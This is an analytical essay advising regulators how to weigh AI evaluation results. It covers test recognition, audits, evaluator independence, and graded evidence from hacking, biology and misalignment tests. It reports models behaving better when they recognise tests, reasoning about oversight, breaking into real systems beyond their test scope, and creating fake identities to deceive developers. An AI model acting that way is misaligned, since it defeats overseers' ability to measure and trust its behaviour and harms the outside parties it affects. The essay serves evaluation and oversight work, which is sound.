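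Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a mistake similar to Google's in around 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least its second such incident. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) OpenAI has seen its models reason more about feedback and oversight, which it calls "metagaming", and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what they write.

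A regulator should ask whether any part of a model's training rewarded or penalised its written reasoning. If it did, reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence that the model behaves well, but reasoning in which the model plans to cheat is still a reason for alarm.

### How recognition changes the statistics

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, gives a simple model of how recognition distorts a test. Let *p* be M's true failure rate, *d* the probability that M recognises a trial as a test, and *e* the share of its failures that M avoids when it does. M fails at rate *p* on trials it does not recognise and at rate *p*(1 − *e*) on those it does. Its average failure rate in the test is

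(1 − *d*)*p* + *dp*(1 − *e*) = *p*(1 − *de*)

Suppose a regulator wants to know that M fails less than 1% of the time, and asks for 299 trials without a failure. M's true failure rate is 3%, so it ought not to pass, but its chance of passing rises with *d* and *e*:

| Chance of recognising a trial (*d*) | Share of failures avoided (*e*) | Failure rate in the test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
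| 0 | any | 3% | about 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.84% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.15% | 64% |

The effect is also large in a test that tolerates some failures. In deVadoss's example, a system must show that it fails less than 5% of the time, and it passes if it fails no more than 11 of 400 trials. A system with a true failure rate of 6% has a 0.2% chance of passing if it recognises none of the trials as tests. If it recognises them all and avoids 60% of the failures it would otherwise have, the chance is 74%.

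A regulator can reverse the formula and divide the upper bound from the test by (1 − *de*) to get an upper bound on the true rate. When *d* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9, 299 clean trials support only the claim that M fails less than 3.6% of the time, and the developer would need 1,069 clean trials to support "below 1%". When *d* is 0.95 and *e* is 1, the bound from 299 clean trials is about 20%, and the developer would need 5,990 to support "below 1%". If M recognises every trial and avoids every failure, no number of clean trials can support that claim.

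Nobody has precise values of *d* and *e* for a real model, so the formula is most useful for working out how much recognition would overturn a conclusion. The formula assumes that M recognises each trial independently of the others, but if the trials all look alike, M may recognise all of them or none. With *d* at 0.8 and *e* at 1, a model with a true failure rate of 3% has a 17% chance of passing if recognition is independent, but an 80% chance if it is all or nothing.

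### Auditing a secret sample of real use

deVadoss's remedy is to judge a random sample of M's real work instead of separate test tasks. Before M starts work, an auditor chooses at random which of its next 100,000 requests, say, to check. The auditor then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the list, and the auditor cannot secretly change it later. M handles all the requests as usual. Afterwards the auditor judges M's answers to the chosen requests and opens the envelope, so that everyone can confirm which ones they were.

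Nothing distinguishes a sampled request from the others when it arrives, so M cannot behave better on the sample than on the rest. The failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate in use. If M behaves well because any request could be sampled, it would behave well in use too.

A regulator can use the same sample to grade evaluators who predicted M's failure rate before the audit. Under deVadoss's scoring rule, an evaluator's expected score is highest if they predict the true rate in use. If the regulator instead scored evaluators against a test that M recognises, it would reward those who predicted the misleadingly low rate on that test.

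For the audit to work, the auditor needs records of real use and a way to tell afterwards whether an answer was a failure. The model must not be able to detect the audit while it is answering. The people who judge the answers must be independent of the developer, because a developer that controls the verdicts can get any result it wants. deVadoss supports the proposal with proofs and simulations, but has not tried it on a real AI system.

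The method also cannot help a regulator worried about blackouts decide whether to let anyone use M in the first place, although the regulator could run an audit while only vetted users have access. Checking real requests means reading what users wrote, which raises privacy problems. If the developer has published M for download, there may be no central record of its use.

Random samples also tend to miss rare events. If one request in a million comes from a criminal planning to attack a power station, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Secret samples are better suited to everyday failures, such as wrong medical advice, so regulators will still need deliberate tests for rare disasters.

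### The developer's influence over outside evaluators

The developer still has influence over tests run by outside evaluators, because it usually decides what they can see and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they can fine-tune the model and see some of its internal workings. At the highest level, they can examine and alter its internals and receive detailed information about its training data, its safeguards and the developer's own tests.

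Deeper access helps evaluators find abilities that prompting alone does not reveal, so a pass is more likely to be false when evaluators had limited access. Limited access can also lead to false alarms, because evaluators may lack the time or background information to check a worrying result. Developers have some reason to limit access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

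Time matters as much as access. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. A longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during it that the results no longer apply.

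A developer may also influence which situations the tests cover. In deVadoss's simulations, a developer declares what mixture of tasks its system will face, and an auditor draws the test tasks from that mixture. Systems that failed too often in real use passed the audit 0.2% of the time when developers declared the mixture honestly, and 46% of the time when developers could exaggerate the share of easy tasks without penalty. A large enough penalty for differences between declared and actual use brought the pass rate back almost to 0.2%. To impose such a penalty, a regulator needs to know how people actually use the system.

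Contracts and payment put a different kind of pressure on evaluators. In September 2026, after several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside them, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should also have full editorial control and be open about their methods, their access and the terms of their work. These conditions still allow ordinary fees, so an evaluator that gets most of its income from a few developers may not want to upset them.

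Companies' promises of access are hard to assess until evaluators report what they were able to do. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, pledged in September. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

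Evaluators may also have commitments of their own. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. If such ties bias evaluators, they probably lead them to raise too many alarms, unlike financial ties to developers, which probably make evaluators too willing to pass a model.

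A regulator should worry more about financial ties behind a pass than about ideological ties behind a warning that others have reproduced, because a warning is easier to check than a pass. Neither kind of tie shows that a particular result is wrong.

### When to lower the weight, and how to restore some of it

Gasser and colleagues list signs that a test is becoming less useful. Scores may suddenly approach the maximum, the best models' scores may bunch together, gains on the test may not appear in real use, or test material may turn up in training data. A sudden jump may reflect real improvement rather than gaming. Scores on AISI's Zero Energy network most likely jumped because models had become better at hacking. Regulators also need to check for other explanations of the remaining signs before concluding that a score is worthless.

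Different problems call for different safeguards:

| Reason to lower the weight | What can restore some of it |
|---|---|
| The test tasks may have been in M's training data | New tasks that the developer has not seen |
| M's reasoning or internal activity shows that it recognises tests | The same tasks in conditions like real use, and secret samples once M has users |
| Training rewarded or penalised M's written reasoning | Evidence from M's actions instead of its reasoning |
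| Evaluators had little time or could only send requests | More time, deeper access and the developer's own test records |
| The developer chose the tasks or could edit the findings | Independent choice of tasks, editorial control and published terms |
| The evaluator depends on the developer for income | A second evaluator with different funding |

Gasser and colleagues want several evaluators with different incentives, regular independent reviews of the tests, and tests that expire unless someone revalidates them. Using several evaluators protects well against one company's influence but less well against evaluation awareness, because their agreement is weak evidence if they all use tests that M can recognise.

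A regulator can also match the level of access it demands to the decision being made. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lowest level may be enough for a minor update to an existing model, and the middle level for a release that is much more capable than its predecessor. They consider the highest level suitable when the decision to release depends on the test results. A regulator that makes release conditional on test results should therefore expect evaluators to have had the highest level of access. If evaluators could only send M requests for a week, a pass should not be enough to approve release, but an attack that M completed in that week would still be a good reason to refuse it.

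The safeguards work least well against a model that behaves well in tests and in nearly all ordinary use, but badly in some rare situation that matters. Realistic replays might not include that situation, and a secret sample would probably miss it. Examining the model's internals might help, but finding signs of recognition does not yet show what the model would do. A regulator that fears this danger should not lift a restriction on M because of a pass alone, even if the evaluators were independent and had all the access they asked for.

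## Grade the science, risk by risk

A regulator can check a test report and rule out cheating but still not know how far to trust that kind of test. That depends on the test's maturity, or how well established it is. Some AI tests are mature. For example, before an AI product that looks for eye disease went on sale in the United States, researchers compared its results with experts' judgments on more than 800 patients. Nobody has made a comparable check of the tests for whether a frontier model would secretly work against its developers.

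Five questions are enough for a rough grade:

1. *Validity.* Has anyone shown that the result supports the claim people draw from it?
2. *Error rates.* Does anyone know how often the test misses the danger, and how often it raises a false alarm?
3. *Replication.* Do other teams get the same result?
4. *Protocol.* Have testers agreed on how to run and score the test?
5. *Track record.* Have predictions based on the test come true?

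A regulator should put validity first rather than simply add up the answers. Astrologers who work from the same tables will draw up the same horoscope, so they do well on replication and protocol, but the horoscope predicts nothing. A sensible rule is to grade a test low if nobody has shown it is valid for the claim in question, medium if it is valid but its error rates or track record are missing, and high only if the answers to all five questions are mostly yes.

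### How two older fields ask these questions

In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) how to ensure that forensic evidence in criminal trials was scientifically valid. By then, courts had cleared a number of people convicted partly on such evidence. PCAST responded with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), which covers methods that try to match a crime-scene sample to a suspect, such as comparing fingerprints, bitemarks or marks on bullets.

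PCAST distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies show that the same examiner reaches the same answer twice, that different examiners agree, and that their answers are accurate. Validity as applied means that an examiner used the method properly in a particular case. Grading maturity resembles assessing foundational validity, and checking one AI test report resembles assessing validity as applied.

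Fingerprint examiners rely on their own judgement, so PCAST looked for studies in which researchers gave many examiners prints from known fingers and counted the wrong matches. It found two good ones. Allowing for chance, the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to the other. PCAST still accepted fingerprint analysis as foundationally valid, but wanted juries to hear the error rates. It rejected bitemark analysis. It found only one suitable study of matching bullets to guns and did not consider that enough.

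PCAST did not accept professional experience as a substitute for such studies. An examiner can work for thirty years without finding out which identifications were wrong. An expert red teamer who feels sure a model is harmless is in a similar position until somebody checks such judgements against known answers. John Butler of NIST asked forensic scientists, "Do you have data to support your claims?" Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016) summarises PCAST's finding as "too often the answer is no".

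Forensic science is an imperfect model for AI regulators. PCAST (2017) wrote in an addendum that its subject was when courts should admit expert testimony based on forensic methods. A court either admits testimony or excludes it, while a regulator has more choices.

The FDA's treatment of biomarkers is closer to what an AI regulator needs. A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as a protein that appears in urine when the kidneys are damaged. Drug developers use biomarkers as early warnings. The FDA can qualify a biomarker for a "context of use", meaning a specific purpose and set of circumstances. Any company can then use it in that context without proving again that it works.

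In 2008 the FDA accepted seven urinary biomarkers as signs of kidney damage in studies on rats. It did not qualify a set of six for early trials in healthy human volunteers until 2018. Both uses relied on much the same idea, but evidence from rats was not enough to support a claim about people. AI tests likewise need a separate grade for each claim they are used to support.

Biomarker researchers can give a rat a drug known to harm kidneys, measure the protein, and then check the kidney for damage under a microscope. AI testers can rarely check their results this directly, and the grades below depend largely on how close they can come to doing so.

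### Hacking tests show ability better than safety

AISI's test of three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy network is among the strongest evidence in the field. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

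| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

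Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains several limits on what this shows about attacks on real companies. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

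A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were in effect attackers who already had a foothold. The result is good evidence that they can take over a network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

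There is little doubt that the test is valid for the narrower claim, because the task closely matches the ability it is meant to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so the 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 78%, though only on this network. The model could plausibly do the same to a real company with a security team, but this test does not establish that.

Nobody knows the error rates, because testers don't know which models can take over defended company networks. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures don't show that it lacks the ability.

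Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports AISI's finding that hacking ability rose sharply between the two models, but it does not replicate the Zero Energy result, because Irregular used different tasks. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

Testers have no common protocol and no scale for comparing the difficulty of different networks. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the easier network, which Claude Mythos Preview solved in April. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder, but cannot say by how much. A regulator therefore cannot use the two sets of results to work out how much more capable the Astra models are.

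Predictions that models will not gain a given ability soon have a poor track record. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to last. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" its new tests on the first try. AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of models' hacking ability this year.

Accidents provide some evidence that abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases show that models can hack some real systems, but four are too few to estimate a success rate, and these systems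 may have been easier to hack than those of a well-run electricity company.

Hacking tests therefore get a medium grade when they raise an alarm and a low grade when a model passes. A pass is also weak evidence about models released a few months later, which may be much better at hacking.

### The best biology trial tested last year's models

By spring 2025, AI models were beating experts at written tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities. These scores alone don't show that o3 could turn an amateur into a virologist, though a regulator who had no other evidence might have concluded that it could.

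Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, where they had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks.

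The tasks imitated the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants worked with a harmless virus. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. The researchers registered this measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models' safety filters were off.

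Almost nobody finished, with or without AI:

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had little chance of detecting a difference, and its result does not prove that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

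A regulator can use these figures to work out how reassuring the result is. Suppose it initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. A trial would fail to find a significant effect about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. After a trial that found no significant effect, the regulator should still give a doubling a probability of about 40%. If it were instead comparing a tripling with no difference, the probability of a tripling would fall from 50% to about 22%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

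The rest of the data suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. A gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference, so it narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they planned.

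The trial also helps explain why benchmark scores can be misleading. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can often recognize a bad answer, which the beginners could not always do. Models frequently gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

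An uplift study can therefore show whether a model's knowledge reaches the person using it, which a benchmark cannot. Benchmarks alone would have led a regulator to expect a large effect, as would the forecasters. In hacking, by contrast, AISI's forecasts were too low. The regulator therefore cannot correct for forecasting errors by always assuming that the danger is greater, or smaller, than predicted.

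Even a good uplift study doesn't fully reproduce real-world conditions. The participants in this one did each task separately and did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or carry one project through to the end. Real criminals would have to do all of that, which would make their work harder. But they might also spend more than eight weeks, get help from trained people, or be better at getting useful answers out of AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

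The result is also out of date for decisions about new models. The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the paper appeared almost eight months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running. By December 2026 developers had released several generations of newer models, and people had had another year to learn to use them. A regulator deciding whether to allow M's release cannot assume that M would help beginners as little as o3 did.

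Faster trials would help, but a trial of an eight-week laboratory task can't take less than eight weeks. Regulators might do better to use benchmarks the way drug developers use biomarkers, such as a protein that indicates kidney damage. If several trials with different models showed that gains on a benchmark reliably go with gains in the laboratory, testers could use that benchmark to estimate the uplift from a new model. One trial is not enough to establish such a link, and this one suggests that high scores on existing benchmarks do not guarantee much uplift.

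Randomised uplift trials deserve a medium grade as a method. They are valid for the models, people and tasks they cover, and other teams could repeat them, but few teams have run large ones. The 2025 trial deserves a low grade as evidence that today's frontier models give beginners little help. Benchmarks also deserve a low grade as predictors of what beginners can do, although a high score is still a reason to run a trial.

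### Misalignment tests have unknown blind spots

A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe in this and other ways. In the misalignment section, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running throughout a model's behaviour. It adds that safeguards would have some chance of preventing a catastrophe if any of this were wrong. Anthropic rated the risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

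Three researchers at METR, which evaluates frontier models, then examined the argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

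METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low in July because the model was unable to cause a catastrophe. Inability is easier to test than a model's inclinations, but it disappears as models improve, and hacking ability has grown enormously within a year. Once models can cause a catastrophe, a regulator has to rely on evidence about their inclinations and about the safeguards, which is where the reviewers found Anthropic's case weak. Their agreement about July therefore didn't require a method for showing that the risk is low next year, and they could still lack one.

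The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not rerun the tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

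Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just taught them to do well on those tests. Companies also don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove wrong. These problems weaken the science's validity, protocol and track record, because nobody can check predictions that weren't clearly stated.

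Anthropic's search for past incidents provides rare evidence on error rates. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real system. The scan had missed some records of tests with internet access, including one that contained a fourth case, and Anthropic noticed the omission only when it was gathering material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This process found the same four cases and no others as serious.

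The wider scan found all four known cases again, which is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these cases when it set up the scan. Break-ins leave visible traces, such as the addresses of outside computers. A model that quietly did poor work on safety research would be much harder to find, and nobody has a set of confirmed real cases to measure how often the tests miss it.

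Tests by different teams can also produce opposite results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked security systems it was supposed to leave alone, while the newer Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked outside targets without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 did, and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Both results may be accurate, because a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. A regulator that saw only one of them would get the wrong idea of how Astra behaves in general.

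Testers may agree about what a model did but disagree about why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested.

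METR has had a similar experience with the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. Early in 2026 Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. By November METR had much deeper access, and its researchers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July. However, they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

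Outsiders cannot easily settle that question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Deeper access gives reviewers more evidence, but not a method for drawing a conclusion from it.

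Misalignment tests therefore get a low grade. A single failure can still be strong evidence, as when Mythos 5 interfered with real organisations. But these tests cannot yet show how often a model would misbehave in new situations, and a pass is very weak evidence about a model capable enough to be dangerous.

### Narrow products have right answers

A product is much easier to test when it does one job and someone can check the result. IDx-DR, for example, is an AI system that examines eye photographs of people with diabetes and decides whether they need to see a specialist about retinal damage that can cause blindness. Its makers tested it at ten primary care sites in the United States. For 819 patients, they could compare its decision with that of experts who worked from more detailed images.

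| | IDx-DR referred the patient | IDx-DR did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Disease absent | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The system caught 87% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90% of those without it, exceeding the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. The FDA authorised the product in 2018. A regulator could see how many patients the system would miss and weigh that against how many people with diabetes never get an eye examination.

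Like a drug trial, this test needs no theory of how the product works. The researchers tried the product on the kind of patients and in the kind of clinic it was meant for, and they had a reliable diagnosis for each patient. The disease was common enough that 819 patients were enough to measure both kinds of error. None of this is true of a test for whether M would help someone black out a region.

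But a medical purpose does not guarantee a high grade. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system from the software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the system on their own hospital's patients. It had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. It also performed substantially worse than the developer had reported. The diagnoses needed to check the warnings were available all along, but hospitals had relied on the system before enough outsiders had made the comparison.

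The high grade also applies only to the stated use, not to the product in general. IDx-DR's results do not show that it can find other eye diseases or that it works with a different camera. If a company puts a general chatbot into a medical device, patients can ask it about anything, and a trial on one disease covers only a small part of what it will do. Such a product is closer to a frontier model than to IDx-DR, even though a medical regulator oversees it.

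### The grades in December 2026

Regulators will need to revise these grades as methods improve and as models become too capable for the tests. They should also grade an individual test lower if it falls short of the best work in its area.

| Kind of test | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Medium for an alarm, low for a pass | Networks with active defenders, separate tests of breaking in and of spreading from a foothold, and several teams testing many companies' models on the same networks |
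| Biology | Medium for uplift trials on the models they tested, low for conclusions about newer models | Larger trials with current models, and evidence that a quick benchmark predicts the results of such trials |
| Misalignment | Low | Models with known hidden faults on which to measure how many the tests miss, agreement between different teams' tests, and clear predictions that outsiders can check |
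| Narrow products | High for the stated use, if an independent trial supports it | Trials at more sites and on more kinds of patient, with a new trial when the product or its use changes |

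## Set the weight and write it into the rule

Regulators should decide how much weight to give a test result before they see it, because afterwards the people it affects will argue for whatever weight suits them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that experts agree on thresholds while they design a test rather than debate them during it. That isn't always possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that lists worrying abilities for which the right threshold is "not clear at present". Even then, regulators can say in advance what will happen until someone works out the threshold.

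### What a pass and an alarm may each do

A test result can have four effects, in rising order of weight:

- *Inform*: officials consider the result alongside other evidence, but it changes nothing by itself.
- *Trigger scrutiny*: somebody has to run more tests or hand over records, perhaps during a pause of a few weeks.
- *Set conditions*: the regulator imposes or lifts a restriction that it can reverse and will review on a stated date. This could be anything from identity checks to a temporary block.
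- *Decide*: the result settles the matter until new evidence appears.

The table below combines the costs and grades discussed so far, and no regulator has adopted it. Each cell gives the strongest use a regulator may make of a test result.

| Use of the result | Low-grade test | Medium-grade test | High-grade test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which models to examine | Pass informs; alarm triggers scrutiny | Pass informs; alarm triggers scrutiny | Pass decides; alarm triggers scrutiny |
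| Setting conditions of use | Pass informs; alarm triggers scrutiny | Pass and alarm both set conditions | Pass and alarm both decide |
| Releasing or blocking a model | Pass informs; alarm triggers scrutiny | Pass informs; alarm sets conditions | Pass and alarm both decide |
| Penalising a developer | Pass informs; alarm triggers scrutiny | Pass informs; alarm triggers scrutiny | Pass and alarm both decide, after a hearing |

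Nobody has shown that a low-grade test supports the claim people draw from it, so regulators should not relax any requirement because a system passes one. An alarm from such a test may also be wrong, but the effort of checking it is usually small compared with the harm of ignoring a real danger. If another team reproduces the alarm and the behaviour is itself dangerous, regulators can treat the result as medium-grade.

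Medium-grade tests are valid, but nobody knows how many dangerous models they miss. This matters most when a model passes, especially if the decision is hard to undo. Mukundan and colleagues tell assessors to ask whether anyone can detect an error and reverse its consequences. A regulator may therefore rely on a medium-grade pass to loosen a condition of use, which it can restore, but not to clear a release, which it might be unable to undo.

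With a high-grade test, the regulator knows both error rates and can apply the expected-cost rule to either result. It must still hold a hearing before penalizing a company, because a company that did nothing wrong may never recover its reputation. Any result the regulator reports to legislators or the public serves only as information, and the regulator should word it according to the test's grade.

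Some kinds of test, such as hacking tests, have one grade for an alarm and another for a pass, so each result goes in its own column. The regulator should also not combine different tests into one score. Mukundan and colleagues warn that averaging can hide a serious weakness on one point behind strong evidence on another. For example, excellent results on bias should not cancel out M's attack on the electricity company.

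### One-way triggers

Under a one-way trigger, a regulator must act when a product fails a test, but a pass is not enough to clear the product. Chemical regulators already use one. To find out whether a chemical damages eyes, laboratories apply it to corneas from slaughtered cattle and measure how cloudy and leaky the corneas become. Under the OECD's *Test Guideline 437 on Bovine Corneal Opacity And Permeability Test Method* (2020), a result that indicates serious damage is enough to put a chemical in the most severe category. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets testing standards, adopted the guideline in 2009 but did not extend it to clearing harmless chemicals until 2013, after a second evaluation.

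The guideline gives separate error rates for flagging chemicals that cause serious damage and for clearing harmless ones. Judged against tests on live rabbits, the standard version of the cornea test wrongly flags 25% of chemicals that do not cause serious damage and misses 14% of those that do. When used to clear chemicals, it wrongly cleared none of the 107 in the study that needed a warning, but it failed to clear 69% of the harmless ones. Chemicals that are neither flagged nor cleared go on to other tests. A regulator could treat AI tests the same way, and let a pass clear a model only after a separate study has measured how many dangerous models pass.

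The alarm also has to be hard to explain away. Under the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a drug maker whose batch fails a laboratory test has to investigate, and it should not blame the laboratory unless the investigation clearly establishes a laboratory cause. It must reject a finished batch that fails its specification, and it still has to find out whether other batches have the same fault. M's developer could likewise be required to show what went wrong in the hacking test before setting the result aside.

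The main drawback of a one-way trigger is that a false alarm restricts a safe model until somebody finds the mistake. Less obviously, the trigger gives developers good reason to test as gently as possible, because they gain nothing from a pass and may lose a lot from an alarm. The regulator therefore has to specify how hard the testers must try, or choose the testers itself.

A trigger can also be too sensitive. When Kaur uses 520 prompts to tell a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 0.5% rate, a single harmful answer favours the lower rate. By the same formula, it takes at least four to favour the higher rate. A rule that treats one failure as binding suits attacks on power stations, but a rule about rude answers should set a minimum number of failures.

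### Safety margins

A regulator can set the alarm threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous. The margin has to cover several kinds of error. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, mentions tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, improvements after the test, and safeguards that attackers get around.

Results on Irregular's 226 hacking challenges show how large a margin may need to be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Suppose a regulator had decided that solving 80 was dangerous and set the alarm at 60. Sol would have stayed well below the alarm, and Astra would already have been over the danger level. An alarm at 30 would have given warning one model earlier, but it would also have restricted Sol, whose score was less than half the danger level.

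That is the drawback of a wide margin, but a narrow one fails when a model's ability jumps. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that testers can see a model getting closer. Counting the steps a model completes lets them see this, but recording only whether the whole attack succeeded does not.

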